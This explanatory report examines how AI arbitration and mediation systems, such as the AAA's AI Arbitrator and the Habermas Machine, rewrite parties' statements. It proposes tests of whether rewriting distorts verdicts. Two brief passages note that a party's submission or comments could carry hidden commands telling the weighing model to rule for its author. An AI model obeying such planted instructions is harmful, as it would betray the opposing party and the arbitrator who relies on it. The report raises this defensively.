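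A limited search found no study that varies fairness, loyalty or rights framing for an AI mediator or arbitrator. In one of the nearest studies, Chen and colleagues gave their simulated parties different conflict styles, such as competing, compromising or avoiding. These styles differ in how hard a party pushes and how much it cooperates, but a competing party could appeal to loyalty, to rights or to neither. In another, Hale and Gratch compared mediators on a single quarrel between a buyer and a seller, so they did not vary the moral terms of the complaint.

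A direct test would keep the facts about Ana and Ben the same and change only whether she says he was disloyal, treated her unfairly or violated the firm's rights. It would also need versions in which she can prove that he approached the clients, to show whether evidence changes the verdict more than the label does. And it would have to include Ben's reply, because a mediator hears both sides and nearly all of the experiments described here gave the model only one.

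## Checking the rewritten statement before it is weighed

Since a neutral retelling can change a verdict, someone should check the rewritten statement before a model or an arbitrator relies on it. The party who wrote the original can catch some errors. Ana knows what she meant, and she will probably notice if a summary leaves out her demand for repayment. But because she wants to win, she has little reason to object to a summary that improves her case. Designers can add checks that don't depend on either party's honesty, mainly by changing the text in a controlled way and comparing the verdicts.

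### How the AAA's AI Arbitrator uses the parties

The AI Arbitrator prompts the parties to check its summaries. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The AAA says the platform now also takes commercial cases of the same kind. According to the AAA's July 2026 *Release Notes*, the platform handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California.

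Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), both parties must agree to use the AI system, and they consent to it making a preliminary decision. The claimant submits a statement with evidence and legal authority, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The process then has five steps.

1. The system extracts each party's claims, evidence and legal arguments and summarizes them. The parties confirm or edit the result.
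2. It writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, and edits the list of key issues.
4. The system analyzes those issues and drafts an award.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs and issues the award.

The parties never see the analysis in the fourth step or the draft award. If the system summarizes Ana's accusation correctly but then weakens it while analyzing the issues, only the arbitrator can notice. Once the award is issued, the parties can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but not to reconsider the decision. American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, according to David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute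 Resolution* (2026). Ana's best chance to correct a misreading is therefore before the arbitrator decides.

Ana and Ben might qualify, because their dispute has two parties and she wants money, but their case could still be a poor fit. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* described the system as not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. If no email or letter records who made the first approach, an arbitrator would want to hear from Ben and the clients in person.

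The Association estimates that the system shortens cases by 20% to 25% and cuts costs by at least 35%, but it does not seem to have published how often parties correct the summaries. There may be few corrections to count. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A correction rate would be hard to interpret by itself. If parties changed only 2% of summaries, the summaries might be excellent, or the parties might have clicked "confirm" without reading them.

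### What the parties can catch

Parties are well placed to spot a missing claim. If Ana asked for half the fees and an apology, and the summary mentions only the fees, she can point out the omission. She is also likely to notice a reversal, such as a sentence in which she accepts that the clients were free to leave. Both errors hurt her, and she can recognize them without legal training.

She might even catch a software fault. According to the July 2026 release notes, one page may wrongly show that the claimant filed no position statement, and the case summary may fail to appear. The Association asks users who see either fault to contact it so it can confirm that the arbitrator has the missing material.

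The American Arbitration Association also expects the check to make parties more willing to accept the result. In its December 2025 podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the Association's president, Bridget McCormack, explains that the system restates each party's claims and evidence and asks, "Did I get it right?" She cites research in which people who felt heard were more willing to accept a decision against them. That is a real benefit, but people can feel heard even when the summary is inaccurate. Ana, for example, could feel heard by a mediator who tells her that she is hurt but drops her accusation.

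Confirmation also requires the party to participate. When someone misses a deadline or submits nothing, the platform organizes whatever it has and flags the gaps for the arbitrator, according to a January 2026 update from the American Arbitration Association. If Ben sends three sentences and never logs in again, nobody on his side checks how the system summarized them.

### What the parties miss or put back

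Suppose Ana says that Ben "stole our clients", and the system rewrites this as "Ana alleges that Ben solicited the firm's clients in breach of contract." Ana never alleged this, but it is a better argument than her own, and she may well confirm it in good faith.

Ben comments on the case summary too, so he could catch the change, but he will probably assume that the allegation came from Ana and use his comments to deny it rather than to point out that she never made it. A designer could improve his chances by asking him specifically whether the summary attributes anything to Ana that is not in her submission. Ben had to read her submission to answer it, and he has good reason to look for additions. Ana could answer the same question about the summary of Ben's reply, and might notice that his "right to earn a living" had become a "fundamental right".

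The opposite problem arises if the rewriter removes "stole" and Ana demands it back. She may have a good reason, since the rewriter may have removed the accusation along with the word. The mediator can settle this with the unpacking test. The summary should include any conduct she names, such as emails to three clients while Ben was still her partner. If she names none, it should use "stole" only when quoting her.

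The AAA's process doesn't depend on Ana winning this argument, because her comments go to the human arbitrator. She could write "He STOLE them" there, and the arbitrator would read it however neutral the summary was. In a system where a model reads the comments, rhetoric and planted instructions could bypass the rewriter, so the comments would need the same treatment as the submission.

A party can also improve a submission before filing it. The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. Dechert, a law firm, suggests using it to test a case file before the proceeding. Ana could run one version with "betrayed" and another with "breached her trust", then file whichever did better. Changing the wording would not help her if the system weighed only her claims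 and grounds.

### The critique round of the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers built the Habermas Machine to help small groups write a shared statement about a political question (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Each member writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how the members would rank them. The members then rank the most promising drafts and write critiques of the winner. The language model uses the critiques to write new versions, and the members choose again.

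Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The successful statements included dissenting views while still reflecting the majority's view, so the critiques did more than let the majority repeat itself.

Because everyone in the group judges the same text, a sentence that flatters one member is likely to make another less willing to support the statement. The AAA's first step lacks this protection against flattery, because each party confirms a summary of their own case. Its second step is closer to the Habermas Machine, because both sides comment on one summary.

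However, members of a discussion group decide whether they can endorse a statement, whereas a mediator should ask the parties whether it reports each side correctly, even if they disagree with it. Ben will never endorse "Ben betrayed the firm", so a model that kept revising until he and Ana both liked the text would have to remove the accusation. A mediator can still use the written critiques and the second draft, but someone also has to check that draft, since a revision that fixes one error can introduce another.

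### Checks that need no party

The most direct check is to have the weighing model judge the dispute from the original statements and again from the rewritten ones. Each version needs several runs, because the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. If the model makes Ben pay in 14 of 20 runs with the originals and in 6 of 20 with the rewrites (invented figures), the rewriting has almost certainly affected the outcome.

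That result would not show which version misled the model, so a person has to read both texts. The word "stole" may have swayed it in the original, or the rewriter may have dropped Ana's best argument. The check also brings back the danger that the rewriter was meant to remove, because an original may contain a hidden command to rule for its author. The designer should run the originals separately and use the result only as a warning, not as the proposal.

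Another check is to apply the same rule to both sides, with the same model, instruction and treatment of quotations, and a length limit in proportion to each original. This is necessary but not enough, because an instruction to remove harsh words changes Ana's statement and leaves Ben's alone. The designer can test the rule by swapping the styles, so that Ana writes calmly that a firm is entitled to keep the relationships it paid for, while Ben writes that she is "robbing" him of his living. If the rewriter softens Ana's "stole" but keeps Ben's "robbing", the problem is how it treats the two positions, not only the words they use.

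The designer can also exchange the names to test whether they affect the amount each partner receives. Ben becomes the partner who stayed and Ana the one who left, and no other detail changes. The partner who stayed should receive the same amount as before. If the amount changes by more than it does between repeated runs, the system is responding to the names, or to something it associates with them, such as gender. The designer should also put the exchanged version through the rewriter, in case the rewriter uses "Ana claims" and "Ben explains" regardless of who is accused.

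The parties' formal roles can also be swapped, though the results are harder to interpret. Ben could file first and ask for a ruling that he owes nothing. This should not change the verdict when the evidence is clear, but it might legitimately do so when the evidence is thin, because the side that brings a claim usually has to prove it. A changed verdict is suspicious only if the burden of proof stayed with the same party.

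Finally, the original statement should remain available beside the summary, with each line of the summary linked to the passage it came from. An arbitrator who doubts that Ana alleged a breach of contract can then check what she wrote. Reading the word "betrayed" may influence the arbitrator, but an arbitrator who sees only the summary cannot discover that it is wrong.

The original statement may go unread even when it is available. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it may be mistaken, could lead arbitrators to approve the system's reasoning instead of doing their own. Time pressure could add to this risk, since the AAA's rules make the award due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback stage. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* observes that the AAA had published no firm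 guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. The software does require arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues before moving on to the amounts, and the July 2026 release fixed a fault that had let them move on without doing so.

### Measuring how much of the framing survives

These checks can show that a rewrite changed a verdict, but a designer also needs to know how much of a moral framing's influence survives rewriting. One way to measure this is to write two versions of a statement with the same facts, one plain and one with a moral framing added, and compare the gap between their verdicts before and after rewriting.

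Let V be the average verdict over many runs, such as the percentage of the disputed fees that the weighing model makes Ben pay. Then:

D before = V(framed statement) − V(plain statement)

D after = V(rewritten framed statement) − V(rewritten plain statement)

surviving share = D after ÷ D before

The plain statement has to go through the rewriter too, because rewriting can change the verdict even on a text with no moral framing. A share of 0 means the framing no longer affects the verdict, and a share of 1 means it affects the verdict as much as before. A share above 1 means the rewriter has amplified the framing's effect, and a share below 0 means the framing now works against the party who used it.

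The test needs two kinds of case. In the unsupported case, Ana writes in her plain statement only that Ben left, that clients followed and that she wants the fees. In the well-grounded case, she also includes emails in which Ben courted three clients while he was a partner and hid it from her. The framed version of each statement adds the same sentence, "Ben betrayed this firm and stole our clients." Ben's reply is the same throughout. The figures in the table are invented.

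| Case | Text the model weighs | Plain | Framed | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Original | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Unsupported | Rewritten | 21% | 24% | 3 points |
| Well-grounded | Original | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Well-grounded | Rewritten | 49% | 61% | 12 points |

The surviving share is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, in the unsupported case and 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80, in the well-grounded one.

These would be good results. In the unsupported case, the added sentence gives the model no grounds for making Ben pay more, so the 12 points come from the label and should mostly disappear. With the emails, the same sentence connects what Ben did to what Ana wants. She is now claiming that he wronged the firm by courting its clients in secret and therefore owes the fees. A rewriter that removed this effect would have removed her claim. Some of the 15 points may still come from the harshness of "stole",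 so a share slightly below 1 may be better than exactly 1.

Testing only one of the two cases could make a bad rewriter look good. A rewriter that deleted all moral language would score close to 0 in both cases, which would look good if the designer tested only unsupported labels. One that copied every statement word for word would score 1 in both, which would look good if the designer tested only well-grounded claims. Averaging the two shares doesn't help, because a rewriter that correctly scored 0 on unsupported labels and 1 on well-grounded claims would have the same average as one that halved the effect of all moral language.

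The share is unreliable when the framing had little effect before rewriting. If D is 1 point before rewriting and 2 points after, the share is 2, but chance could easily produce that. Even the invented results above need many runs. Suppose that verdicts on the same text vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each average comes from 50 runs. The standard error of D is then 10 × √(2/50), or 2 points. The 3 points left in the unsupported case could plausibly be anything from −1 to 7, which puts the share between about −0.1 and 0.6 even if the 12 points are exact. With 200 runs, the range narrows to about 0.1 to 0.4. More runs of one story don't measure the effect in other disputes, so the designer also needs many different cases.

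A low share can also result from a faulty rewrite. In the unsupported case, the rewriter might reach 0.25 by deleting Ana's accusation, when it should have written that she accuses Ben of betrayal but has not said what he did. The designer therefore has to check the rewritten text for value drift as well as measure its effect.

Ben's "right to earn a living" needs the same pair of test cases, one in which he could easily afford a share of the fees and one in which his accounts show that paying would close his business. A rewriter tested only on accusations could remove most of the force of "stole" without weakening "right" at all.

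No study seems to have run this whole design, but one experiment has some of the necessary materials. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some complaints to randomly chosen online jurors. Two language models received the same instruction and decided the same cases, so the experiment varied the model and not the wording. Customers who complain about unauthorized withdrawals presumably often write "stole", and some of them can prove the theft. Researchers could add plain, framed and rewritten versions of each complaint and compare the models' verdicts with the jurors'.
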